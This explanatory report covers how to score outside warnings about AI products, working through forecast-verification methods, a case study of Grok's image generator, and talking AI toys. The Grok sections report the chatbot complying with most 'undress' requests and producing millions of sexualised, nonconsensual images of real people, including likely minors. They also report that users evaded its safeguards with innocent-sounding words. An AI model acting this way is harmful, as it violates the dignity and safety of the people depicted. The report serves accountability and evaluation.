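# How accurate outside groups' warnings about AI products have been

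## What a pre-launch warning is and who gives one

A pre-launch warning is a statement, made before the public can use an AI product, that the product will hurt someone. For example, someone might warn that a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice, or that criminals will use a voice generator to impersonate relatives on the phone. These warnings may come from campaign groups, academics, safety testers or expert advisers. Companies often announce a product before releasing it, and sometimes let a few outsiders try it first, but a warning can also come well before the announcement. Each warning is a forecast, so in principle anyone can later compare it with what happened.

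Meteorologists have long scored their storm and flood warnings this way, and most of the arithmetic below comes from them. Warnings about AI are harder to score because people disagree about whether a chatbot harmed someone, whereas a river gauge can measure a flood. The people who give these warnings also differ greatly in how much of the product they have seen, and they often mix forecasts with other kinds of statements.

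### Warnings, hazards, objections and demands

Strictly defined, a pre-launch warning is a statement by an outside group, made before a launch, that the launch will or may cause a specific harm. An outside group consists of people not employed by the company that makes the product. The harm must be specific because a prediction like "this will end badly" fits almost any later event.

Suppose a company plans to release a talking tutor for schoolchildren, and a children's charity sends it this (invented) letter:

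- "Posing as a thirteen-year-old, our tester got a crash-diet plan from the tutor within four minutes."
- "If you release it in September, children will need medical treatment after following its advice before the school year is out."
- "No company should profit from a child's trust in a machine."
- "Cancel the release."

Only the sentence about medical treatment is a warning. The crash-diet sentence reports a hazard, meaning a fault or capability that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. Anyone with access to the tutor can check it today by repeating the test. The sentence about profit is a moral objection, which no event could prove right or wrong. "Cancel the release" is a demand, and whether the company agrees to it has no bearing on whether children would have come to harm.

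These are easy to confuse. A charity whose crash-diet test holds up may claim that its forecast has come true, even though no child has yet followed the diet. If the school year passes without a medical case, the company may claim to have answered the objection about profit, which never depended on medical cases.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, and the paper counts near misses as hazards. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers both incidents and hazards from news reports, according to *Towards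 a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). A scorer who treated every entry as a harm would therefore count some warnings as correct when no harm had occurred. For scoring purposes, an incident is an event in which someone was harmed.

Warnings that say something "may" happen are hard to score. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) separates scenarios about a technology into predictive ones (what will happen), explorative ones (what could happen) and normative ones (how to reach a chosen target). Many warnings sound predictive but are explorative when read closely. For example, a year in which no child needs treatment doesn't disprove "Children may need treatment." That statement still counts as a warning, but a scorer can do little with it unless it includes a probability or at least a deadline.

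The charity's forecast also contains an "if". That makes it a conditional forecast, void if the company never releases the tutor.

### Why a new feature can be a launch

A launch is the first public release of a product, or of a feature that materially changes what the product can do. Features count because AI products change so much after people start using them. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that only writes text, then adds an image generator two years later. A warning about faked photographs written between the two releases is a pre-launch warning, because the chatbot could not produce images until the generator was added. The time allowed for the harm to appear starts on the day the image generator is released to the public.

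*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a formal evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined. It says that an updated language model needs a fresh review and that a finding should not automatically carry over to a different group of users. The paper is about what a safety certificate should cover, but a warning goes out of date in the same way. People can still disagree about what counts as "materially" different. Adding a memory that stores what each child has told the tutor probably counts as a launch, while giving the tutor a new voice probably does not.

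### Five kinds of outsider

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of evaluation that runs from a company's own staff, through testers under contract, to independent third parties. Warnings also come from two groups outside this spectrum, campaigners, who may not do any testing, and advisers appointed by the company.

Campaigners usually know the least about the product. They base their warnings on the announcement and on what earlier products did. They aren't bound by confidentiality agreements, so their warnings are the easiest to find afterwards. They have an incentive to raise alarm, because a group that depends on donations and press coverage gains from a striking prediction and loses little from a wrong one if nobody checks. But the announcement can give them enough information to predict a harm that follows from the product's purpose.

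Academics mostly test what the public can use, so they usually test a new product after its launch. A pre-launch warning from a university group therefore tends to extrapolate from an older version or a competitor's system. Journals reward finding faults, though they also expect authors to show their methods. Academics who test without permission take a risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose access to them or face legal threats.

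Contracted testers see a product before its release, but there are limits on what they can say publicly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one company's terms. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result. One sample clause treats as confidential anything that a tester creates or discovers by using an unreleased OpenAI model. Several testers have published reports after such a review. Even so, a tester may have privately warned of a harm that seems, from the public record, to have come without warning.

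Early access is also often brief and limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and that many can only send it inputs and read its outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that testing usually lasts days rather than weeks.

Independent evaluators are organisations that test AI systems and keep control of their own conclusions. Adan and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and to report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and data. They also need the means to run and repeat tests and to keep operating over time. Taking part in a test is not enough to meet this standard. For example, in a 2025 international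 exercise on AI agents, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record does not show the Kenyan team running a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more, committing to "embedding" them in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A dispute followed over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive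 employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic added that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot, which has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

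Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) nonetheless makes a case for deeper access. It argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, come too late for dangers that arise while the company is still developing the model and using it internally. Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the argument does not depend on its motives. However, the company that grants access also chooses who gets it next time, which gives an evaluator who depends on that choice a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

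Appointed advisers are the outside group closest to the company. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a panel of researchers in fields such as psychology and child development, whose role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI says in the same announcement that it remains responsible for its decisions. Advisers may hear of a feature while there is still time to change it. But they owe their positions to the company, and the public learns of a warning they give in a meeting only if someone discloses it.

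A person can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, a professor who tests an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement is a contracted tester for that product. Incentives are a reason to suspect bias in one direction or the other, but only the track record can show how large that bias is.

### Four outcomes

Once the time allowed has passed, a warning and its outcome fall into one of four cells.

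| | The named harm followed | The named harm did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Outside group warned | Hit | False alarm |
| Outside group did not warn | Miss | Correct silence |

Flood forecasters use the same table, as in Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, but they call "correct silence" "correct negatives". A warning counts as a false alarm only if the launch went ahead. To fill in the table fairly, a scorer needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for what evidence will count as the harm having happened. The table has no separate cell for a warning that names the right kind of harm but is wrong about its size, timing or cause, so a fuller verdict requires judging those four things separately.

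Correct silence is hard to count because nobody can list all the harms that no one predicted and that never happened. A weather service can count the days on which it correctly forecast no flood because it issues a forecast for every day. To count correct silences about AI products, someone must first draw up a closed list of questions, such as "did this product cause this harm within a year of launch?", and note for each whether a group warned of the harm.

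With such a list, precision is the share of warnings that were hits, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. The base rate is the share of all cases, warned of or not, in which the harm occurs. UCAR (2018), an American consortium for atmospheric research, writes it as hits plus misses divided by the total. Precision means little without the base rate, because a group whose warnings are right half the time has done well if the harm follows one launch in twenty, but badly if it follows two in three.

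### Why precision cannot rank two groups

Suppose 10 of 100 launches led to the harm in question, a base rate of 10%. A cautious group warned about 4 of the 100 launches and was right about 3. A vocal group warned about 20 and was right about 9.

| | Cautious group | Vocal group |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 11 |
| Misses | 7 | 1 |
| Correct silences | 89 | 79 |
| Precision | 75% | 45% |
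| Share of harms warned of | 30% | 90% |

The cautious group has much higher precision, but it said nothing about seven of the ten harms, and precision doesn't count misses. CAWCR's *Common Verification Methods*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, explains that sorting cases by what the forecaster said reveals only false alarms, so a full picture also requires sorting them by what happened. In the guide's example, a forecaster who predicted temperatures ten degrees too low would miss almost no extremely cold nights but would give many more false alarms.

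The total number of correct calls is also a poor basis for comparing the two groups. The cautious group was right in 92 cases and the vocal group in 88, but a group that never warned about anything would have been right in 90. For this reason, Florida State University's *Forecast Verification* cautions against judging forecasts of rare events by the percentage that were correct.

The vocal group has ten more false alarms and six fewer misses than the other group, so its warnings are more useful if one miss does more damage than about 1.7 false alarms. Most people would accept that trade if the harm were a death, but they might not if it were a minor annoyance. This comparison is valid only if both groups faced the same 100 launches. A group that looks only at risky products will have better precision because a larger share of those products cause harm.

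### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

Counting hits and false alarms ignores how confident each warning was. When a forecaster gives probabilities, readers can check those too. The five forecasts below are invented, and each covers the year after a launch. The last column counts any forecast of 50% or more as a warning.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
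| Blackmailers use an image app | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 | Hit |
| Fraudsters use a voice cloner on a bank | 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.09 | Hit |
| A homework app leaks pupils' names | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 | False alarm |
| A legal chatbot loses a client's case | 0.3 | Yes (1) | 0.49 | Miss |
| A delivery robot injures a pedestrian | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 | Correct silence |

Precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%, against a base rate of 3 out of 5, or 60%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over the forecasts:

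(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.198

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who knew the base rate in advance and answered 60% every time would score 0.24. This forecaster did a little better than either. The legal chatbot accounts for about half of the total error. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast that fails adds 0.81, more than twice what the homework app added.

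Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Five forecasts are far too few to test this, since each probability appears only once. Calibration alone is also not enough, because the person who answered 60% to every question was perfectly calibrated on this list, but their answers didn't help distinguish the image app from the delivery robot.

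The phrase "serious risk" in a letter doesn't specify a probability. A scorer can assign one, but the Brier score then depends as much on the scorer's choice of number as on the warning itself.

### What a forecaster cannot know

Nanayakkara and colleagues classify the uncertainty in any statement about a technology's consequences as epistemic, aleatory or ontological. Their running example is the use of deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) in an election.

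Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. A forecaster who wrongly believes that true stories spread faster online than false ones will misjudge how far a deepfake travels. Research can correct that belief, and people who have run for office can describe the harassment they faced. Much of the gap between a campaigner who has only a press release and a tester who can use the model is epistemic, and better access narrows it.

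Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty due to chance. For example, whether a particular deepfake goes viral depends partly on luck, which no amount of research can predict. One false alarm or correct warning is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the person who gave it is.

Ontological uncertainty concerns what the forecaster left out entirely. Someone who forgets social media when thinking about election deepfakes cannot consider the harms that arise there. This uncertainty also includes disagreement about what counts as a harm. It tends to lead to missed harms, and one remedy is to ask a wider range of people. In *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), 98 online workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, listed what could go wrong in five uses of AI, including hiring, lending and disease diagnosis. The workers and the model produced similar numbers of distinct harms but significantly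 different types, and their combined list was more varied than either list alone. Nobody checked which of the 4,113 harms later occurred, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the predictions were.

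## Scoring a warning step by step: the Grok image generator

On 14 August 2025, fifteen American consumer, privacy and children's groups wrote to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission about Grok Imagine, an image and video generator. Elon Musk's company xAI had released it ten days earlier as part of its chatbot, Grok. In the letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), the groups predicted what would happen if xAI lifted one of the generator's limits. By the new year, users of X, the social network under the same ownership, were publicly using Grok to undress strangers in images.

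The groups' prediction was mostly correct, though the harm happened somewhat differently than they described. They also made several other claims in the same letter, some of which nobody can settle yet. Scoring the letter takes six steps.

1. Save the exact wording and date of the warning, from the original document.
2. Split it into separate claims, so that one success doesn't carry the rest.
3. For each claim, write down the product, the harm, the people affected, the size, the time and any condition. Where the text gives nothing, leave a blank.
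4. Set a resolution criterion for every claim that an event could settle.
5. Have two coders judge each claim without seeing each other's answers.
6. Give a four-part verdict, which is a separate judgement of whether the warning was right about the kind of harm, its size, its timing and its cause. Each part can be right, partly right, wrong or impossible to tell.

A claim can count as a hit even if the product was only one cause of the harm. The record keeps the marks for size and cause beside the hit, so readers can see when a group named the right harm but exaggerated it.

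A friendly scorer could exaggerate the signers' accuracy by splitting one letter into ten correct claims. The record should therefore hold one main entry per letter, for its central forecast, with the smaller claims listed underneath. A letter with fifteen signatures should also count as one warning.

The two coders need a check too, because people who give the same answer most of the time will often agree by luck. If each coder marks 80% of claims "right" at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts that luck:

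kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agree on 85% of claims would then score (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### What the groups claimed

The Grok case shows why the first step matters. On 5 January 2026, the federation sent a follow-up, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026). In it, the federation dates the first letter to 15 August and presents the follow-up as renewing a call for action over child sexual abuse material. But the body of the August letter contains no warning about sexual images of children. Someone who scored the groups from their later summary would credit them with a forecast they had not made.

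In August the groups were worried about "Spicy", one of four options for turning a picture into a short video, because it could produce nudity. When they tested it on 11 August, it was not available for real photos that users uploaded, but it did work on pictures Grok had generated, which could look like real people. A journalist at The Verge had already received topless videos of Taylor Swift on first using the tool, without asking for nudity. The groups wrote that removing the limit on real photos was a small choice xAI could make at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

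This is a conditional forecast. Filling in the six fields shows how much of it a scorer has to supply.

| Field | In the letter | What a scorer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The "Spicy" option in Grok Imagine | Whether images made through X count |
| Harm | Nonconsensual deepfakes | Whether a picture in a bikini is enough |
| People affected | Real people in uploaded photos | Little, though consent is hard to observe |
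| Size | "A torrent" | A number |
| Time | None | How soon after the change |
| Condition | xAI lifts the limit on real photos | Whether a similar change counts |

Ideally, someone fills in the right-hand column on the day a warning appears. Nobody did that for this letter, and anyone who does it now knows the outcome. The best remaining protection against hindsight is to use figures that existed at the time. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego had counted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, at its peak in 2023. A reasonable criterion would be that, within 90 days of xAI giving users an easy new way to sexualise photos of real people, Grok produces more than 43,000 such images without the subjects' consent. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than still pictures, but 43,000 is a high threshold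 for one product in three months.

### What happened in December and January

The fullest official timeline is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law. It begins well before the letter, in March 2025, when xAI let the @Grok account, which replies to users in public threads on X, make images from text. About a month later the account could also edit existing images. In July xAI gave it the Grok Imagine model, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and post the result on X.

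While the groups were watching a limit in one part of the product, another part had already been editing real photos for about four months. A worker on Grok's image generator told the Washington Post that, from spring 2025 onwards, they often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, also describe a June post on X about such requests that was viewed more than 27 million times. The groups did not mention any of this in August.

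On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the @Grok account in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise.

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January they blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted its image generation to paying subscribers. They extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. The commissioner judged that a response taking ten days or more was too slow, and noted that X said it had halved the violations but gave no total.

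The curbs did not fully stop Grok from producing sexualised images. In February, nine Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account no longer made them but the chatbot still did, even when told that the people shown did not consent, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Months later, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website, though researchers told the magazine that "undressing" of real people seemed to have declined, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

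### How many images, and of whom

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH was not a neutral party, because Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the estimate came out. CCDH's method was simple enough for others to check. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

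The second figure rests on only 101 images, so it is worth working out how far chance could have moved it:

share = 101 / 20,000 = 0.505%

standard error = √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) = 0.050 percentage points

95% range = 0.505% ± (1.96 × 0.050) = about 0.41% to 0.60%

Across all the images, that is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, a margin of nearly a fifth of the estimate in either direction. For sexualised images as a whole, the margin is only about 30,000 either side of 3 million, or 1%.

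These margins cover only sampling error. If the analysis mistook an adult for a child in one in 500 of the 12,995 sexualised images, about 26 of the 101 images counted as showing children would be errors, which is more than the sampling margin of 20. The analysis could also have missed children who looked older. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined a separate sample of over 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and judged that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, but CCDH counted only sexualised images of children, while the AI Forensics figure also includes images that weren't sexualised.

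The definition matters even more. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with what looked like sexual fluids. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, The Jerusalem Post reported. CCDH's figure does not contradict him, because it would include an image of a child in a micro-bikini even though the child isn't naked.

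CCDH also did not look at the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the estimate therefore cannot separate altered photos of real people from figures that Grok invented from a text description. The estimate contains no information on consent, but the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. CCDH did not estimate how many people the images showed. Users often asked for several versions of one photo, so the number of victims could be far below the number of images. The count also excludes pictures that users made privately in the Grok app.

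The New York Times estimated a lower total of 1.8 million. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexual images of women. The two totals conflict less than they seem to, because the Times counted only women while CCDH also included men and children.

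Direct evidence on consent comes from much smaller samples. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin who collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. *Grok'd*, a quick study by the Centre for Information Resilience, covers 1,625 requests for abusive images, 72% of them about women. It includes only requests selected because they were abusive, so it can describe the abuse but not show how common it was. Grok also refused some requests, so not every request produced an image.

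The criterion doesn't require a precise total, and multiplying three-quarters by 3 million would not give a valid one. If only 2.4% of the Times's 1.8 million images showed real people who had not consented, the total would still exceed 43,000. Every sample that touches on consent suggests a far higher share.

### The verdict on the main claim

| Part | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Right | Users sexualised photos of real people without permission |
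| Size | Right | The lowest estimate passes the criterion even if very few images were nonconsensual |
| Timing | Right about the delay, impossible to tell about the date | The flood began about a week after the new button, but the groups never predicted when xAI would act |
| Cause | Partly right | Weak limits mattered, but so did publicity and the public feed |

The groups' mark for size is not impressive, because "torrent" would have described 50,000 images just as well as 3 million. They get credit only for expecting a great many images.

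Two careful coders are most likely to disagree about the condition. Read literally, the forecast was about the "Spicy" option accepting uploaded photos, but the flood of images came mainly through the @Grok account, which did not need that option. A strict coder could therefore call the forecast void. But the groups' point was that little more than a moderation setting kept the product from mass-producing fake nudes of real people, and that xAI might loosen it. In December xAI put photo editing one click away from every picture on X. It seems better to count that change as meeting the condition, and as a launch, but this is a judgement and should be recorded as one.

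The evidence on what caused the surge is mixed. The "Edit Image" button was live for about seven of the nine days before Musk's bikini picture, and the volume stayed comparatively low. The @Grok account had been able to edit photos since the spring. Access alone had therefore not produced a surge, and the sudden rise seems at least partly due to attention, since Musk joined in and the replies appeared in public, where others could copy them. The companies offered another explanation, telling the commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed their safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss".

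Events after 8 January support the groups. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of its first sample, but in close to 10% of images by 13 and 14 January. The new charge for image generation can explain a fall in the number of images, but a change in moderation more easily explains such a large fall in the share that were sexual. The commissioner also concluded that strong safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harm. The groups were right that xAI's choices controlled the flow of sexual images, but they missed how much the social network would amplify it.

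### The letter's other claims

Most of the remaining claims are statements about the product as it stood in August or about the law.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Spicy" output can easily serve blackmail or extortion | Plausible as a capability; too open to score as a forecast |
| It can embarrass people and cause serious harm | Borne out for Grok's images generally |
| xAI's training data probably include many photos of real people | Unsettled |
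| The age check pushes users towards saying they are adults | A hazard that anyone could check in August 2025 |
| xAI is probably breaking laws on intimate images, consumer protection, children's privacy and likeness | Waiting on the courts |

The first two rows were a single claim in the letter, joined by "or". Scored as one claim, it would be true as soon as one person was embarrassed, and the groups would also get credit for predicting extortion. The harm to people in the pictures is easy to document. One woman told X on 5 January that she had not given permission, and the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI that month over deepfakes of her. For extortion, the Canadian commissioner lists "sextortion" among the risks but does not describe a victim. A year without a documented case would not refute "can easily be used", so a scorer would have learned little either way.

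xAI had named the same danger itself. Its privacy assessment mentioned that someone could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, and it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk given the company's safeguards. The outside groups and the company agreed about what could go wrong and disagreed about how likely it was, which is exactly the point on which neither gave a number.

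The claim about training data is harder still to score, because xAI does not disclose what data it trains its models on. The groups reasoned from another image dataset, in which researchers had found an estimated 102 million pictures of real people, and argued that training on such photos makes a generator more likely to reproduce someone's likeness. That may be true, but it mattered less than they expected, because most victims' faces came from photos that users asked Grok to edit. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes a later accusation that Grok's training material included child sexual abuse images, but the accusation alone does not establish what the training data contained.

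The Canadian commissioner found in June 2026 that X and xAI had no valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. This loosely supports the groups' complaint, but it concerns Canadian privacy law and the making of deepfakes, whereas the groups had written about American law and, on consent, mainly about training. The closest test of their theory began on 23 November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection statutes. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replied that it had acted promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

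### Images of children and the warnings from staff

In the August letter, the groups discussed minors as possible users of "Spicy" mode. They did not predict that Grok would make sexual images of minors, although a footnote cites a guide to state laws against such material. The estimated 23,000 images therefore count as a miss for this letter.

Another outsider came closer to a scorable warning that autumn. Fallon McNulty, an executive director at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, said that a company whose model allows explicit content must take "really strong measures" to keep out anything related to children. Futurism's *Grok's Populi* quotes her alongside accounts from xAI workers who had often come across such material. Her remark falls just short of scorable because she described what a company ought to do and only implied the danger, without naming a harm that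 would follow from a particular launch.

The clearest warnings reportedly came from inside the company. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. These teams worked for the company that runs X, so their warnings don't count towards the record of outside groups, and an outside group's failure to mention children still counts as a miss. But outsiders who didn't mention children overlooked a risk that people with a better view of the product could see.

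Oregon alleges that reports of suspected child exploitation sent by xAI and X to the American clearing house also rose, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The increase is consistent with the warning, but it is a poor measure of Grok's output because the reports cover all kinds of suspected exploitation, and companies that have just started looking harder will find more.

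### Investigations and legal costs

Officials reacted quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Brazil, Britain, France and the European Union also investigated. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, was still publishing updates in October in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle pointed out that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under EU law.

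A scorer should check whether each investigation adds new evidence. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on news reporting, and Oregon cites the CCDH estimate directly. Treating the estimate, the articles about it and the lawsuits that quote it as separate confirmations would count one sample of 20,000 images three times. The Canadian findings add more because the commissioner obtained submissions from the companies. But the commissioner took no position on the number of images, and relied on public data and the companies' not denying that the images existed.

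The sums set aside for lawsuits are no better as a measure of the harm from the December flood of images. SpaceX, which became xAI's parent in February 2026, had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that only some of that might stem from Grok's images, though IBTimes UK described the whole sum as tied to Grok. In August, MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reported a newer figure, $354 million, from the company's first quarterly filing. That figure covers disputes over privacy and intellectual property as well as deepfakes, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026).

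### The missing probability

The groups wrote that lifting the limit "would" unleash a torrent. Some readers will take that as near certainty, and others will hear the ordinary emphasis of a campaign letter. The two readings lead to very different Brier scores:

| Reading of "would" | Score, given that the flood came | Score if it had not come |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
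| 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |

The first reading gives an error 64 times as large as the second, for the same words and the same event. Choosing 95% is tempting now that the flood has happened, because it gives the smaller error, but a critic would have been just as tempted to choose it if nothing had happened, because it would have given the larger one.

The groups also gave no probability that xAI would loosen the limit. An official deciding in August whether to act needed that as well as the probability of a torrent if xAI loosened it. A forecaster who put the first at 50% within a year and the second at 95% would have given a 47.5% chance of both. Since both happened, the Brier score for the combined forecast would be (0.475 − 1)² = 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though the conditional part was nearly perfect. Scoring the two parts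 separately would show that the forecaster understood the product well but guessed poorly about the company's plans.

The groups could have avoided most of these problems by adding one sentence. They could have written, for example, that if xAI made it easy to sexualise real people's photos, there was a 90% chance of more than 100,000 nonconsensual images within a month. Coders would still have had to estimate how many images were nonconsensual, but they would not have had to interpret "torrent" or judge how sure the groups were.

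## Deciding whether a harm has happened: talking AI toys

Since 2015, campaigners have warned that talking toys would expose children's secrets, give them unsuitable answers and interfere with their development. These harms are harder to observe than those from Grok, which posted its pictures in public, where several groups could count them within weeks. Children mostly talk to their toys at home, where nobody outside the family hears them. Adults have tested many of these toys, but there is much less evidence about the children who own them. Anyone scoring the warnings must first decide how much evidence is enough to show that a harm has happened.

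### From a failed test to a proven harm

Suppose a group warns that a talking bear will lead children to burn themselves. Four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest, could help determine whether this has happened.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tester makes the product misbehave | An adult gets the bear to explain how to light a match | Whether a child would ever ask |
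| An ordinary user meets the fault | A six-year-old asks about candles and gets the same answer | Whether the child acts on it |
| A person suffers an injury | The child follows the instructions and burns a hand | Whether it would have happened anyway |
| A study finds more injury than without the product | Children with the bear burn themselves more often than similar children without it | Whether the result applies to other toys |

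A failed test is enough to settle a claim about the product, such as "this bear will explain how to light a match". How well it predicts what children will hear depends on how much prompting the tester needed. If the bear brings up matches when asked to sing, children will hear about them, but if an adult needs an hour of leading questions to get that answer, perhaps no child ever will.

One injury can settle a warning when the cause is plain, for example when a saved transcript shows the instructions and the burn came minutes later. Loneliness and slow speech are harder. Many children have these problems without owning a talking bear, so individual cases show little, and researchers have to compare children who have the toy with similar children who don't. Such a study must be large. If 10% of five-year-olds have some social difficulty and a toy raises this to 12%, a study with an 80% chance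 of detecting the increase, at the usual 5% significance level, needs:

children per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² = about 3,800

Some parents may buy a talking bear because their child is already lonely, which would make the bear look harmful even if it had no effect. Assigning the toys by lottery avoids this problem.

### What incident records leave out

In the OECD's terms, a toy's failure in a test reveals a hazard, and a child burning a hand after the toy says where to find matches is an incident. When a toy gives a child an unsafe answer, that can be either. Hearing where the matches are does no harm by itself, but hearing a graphic description of sex might.

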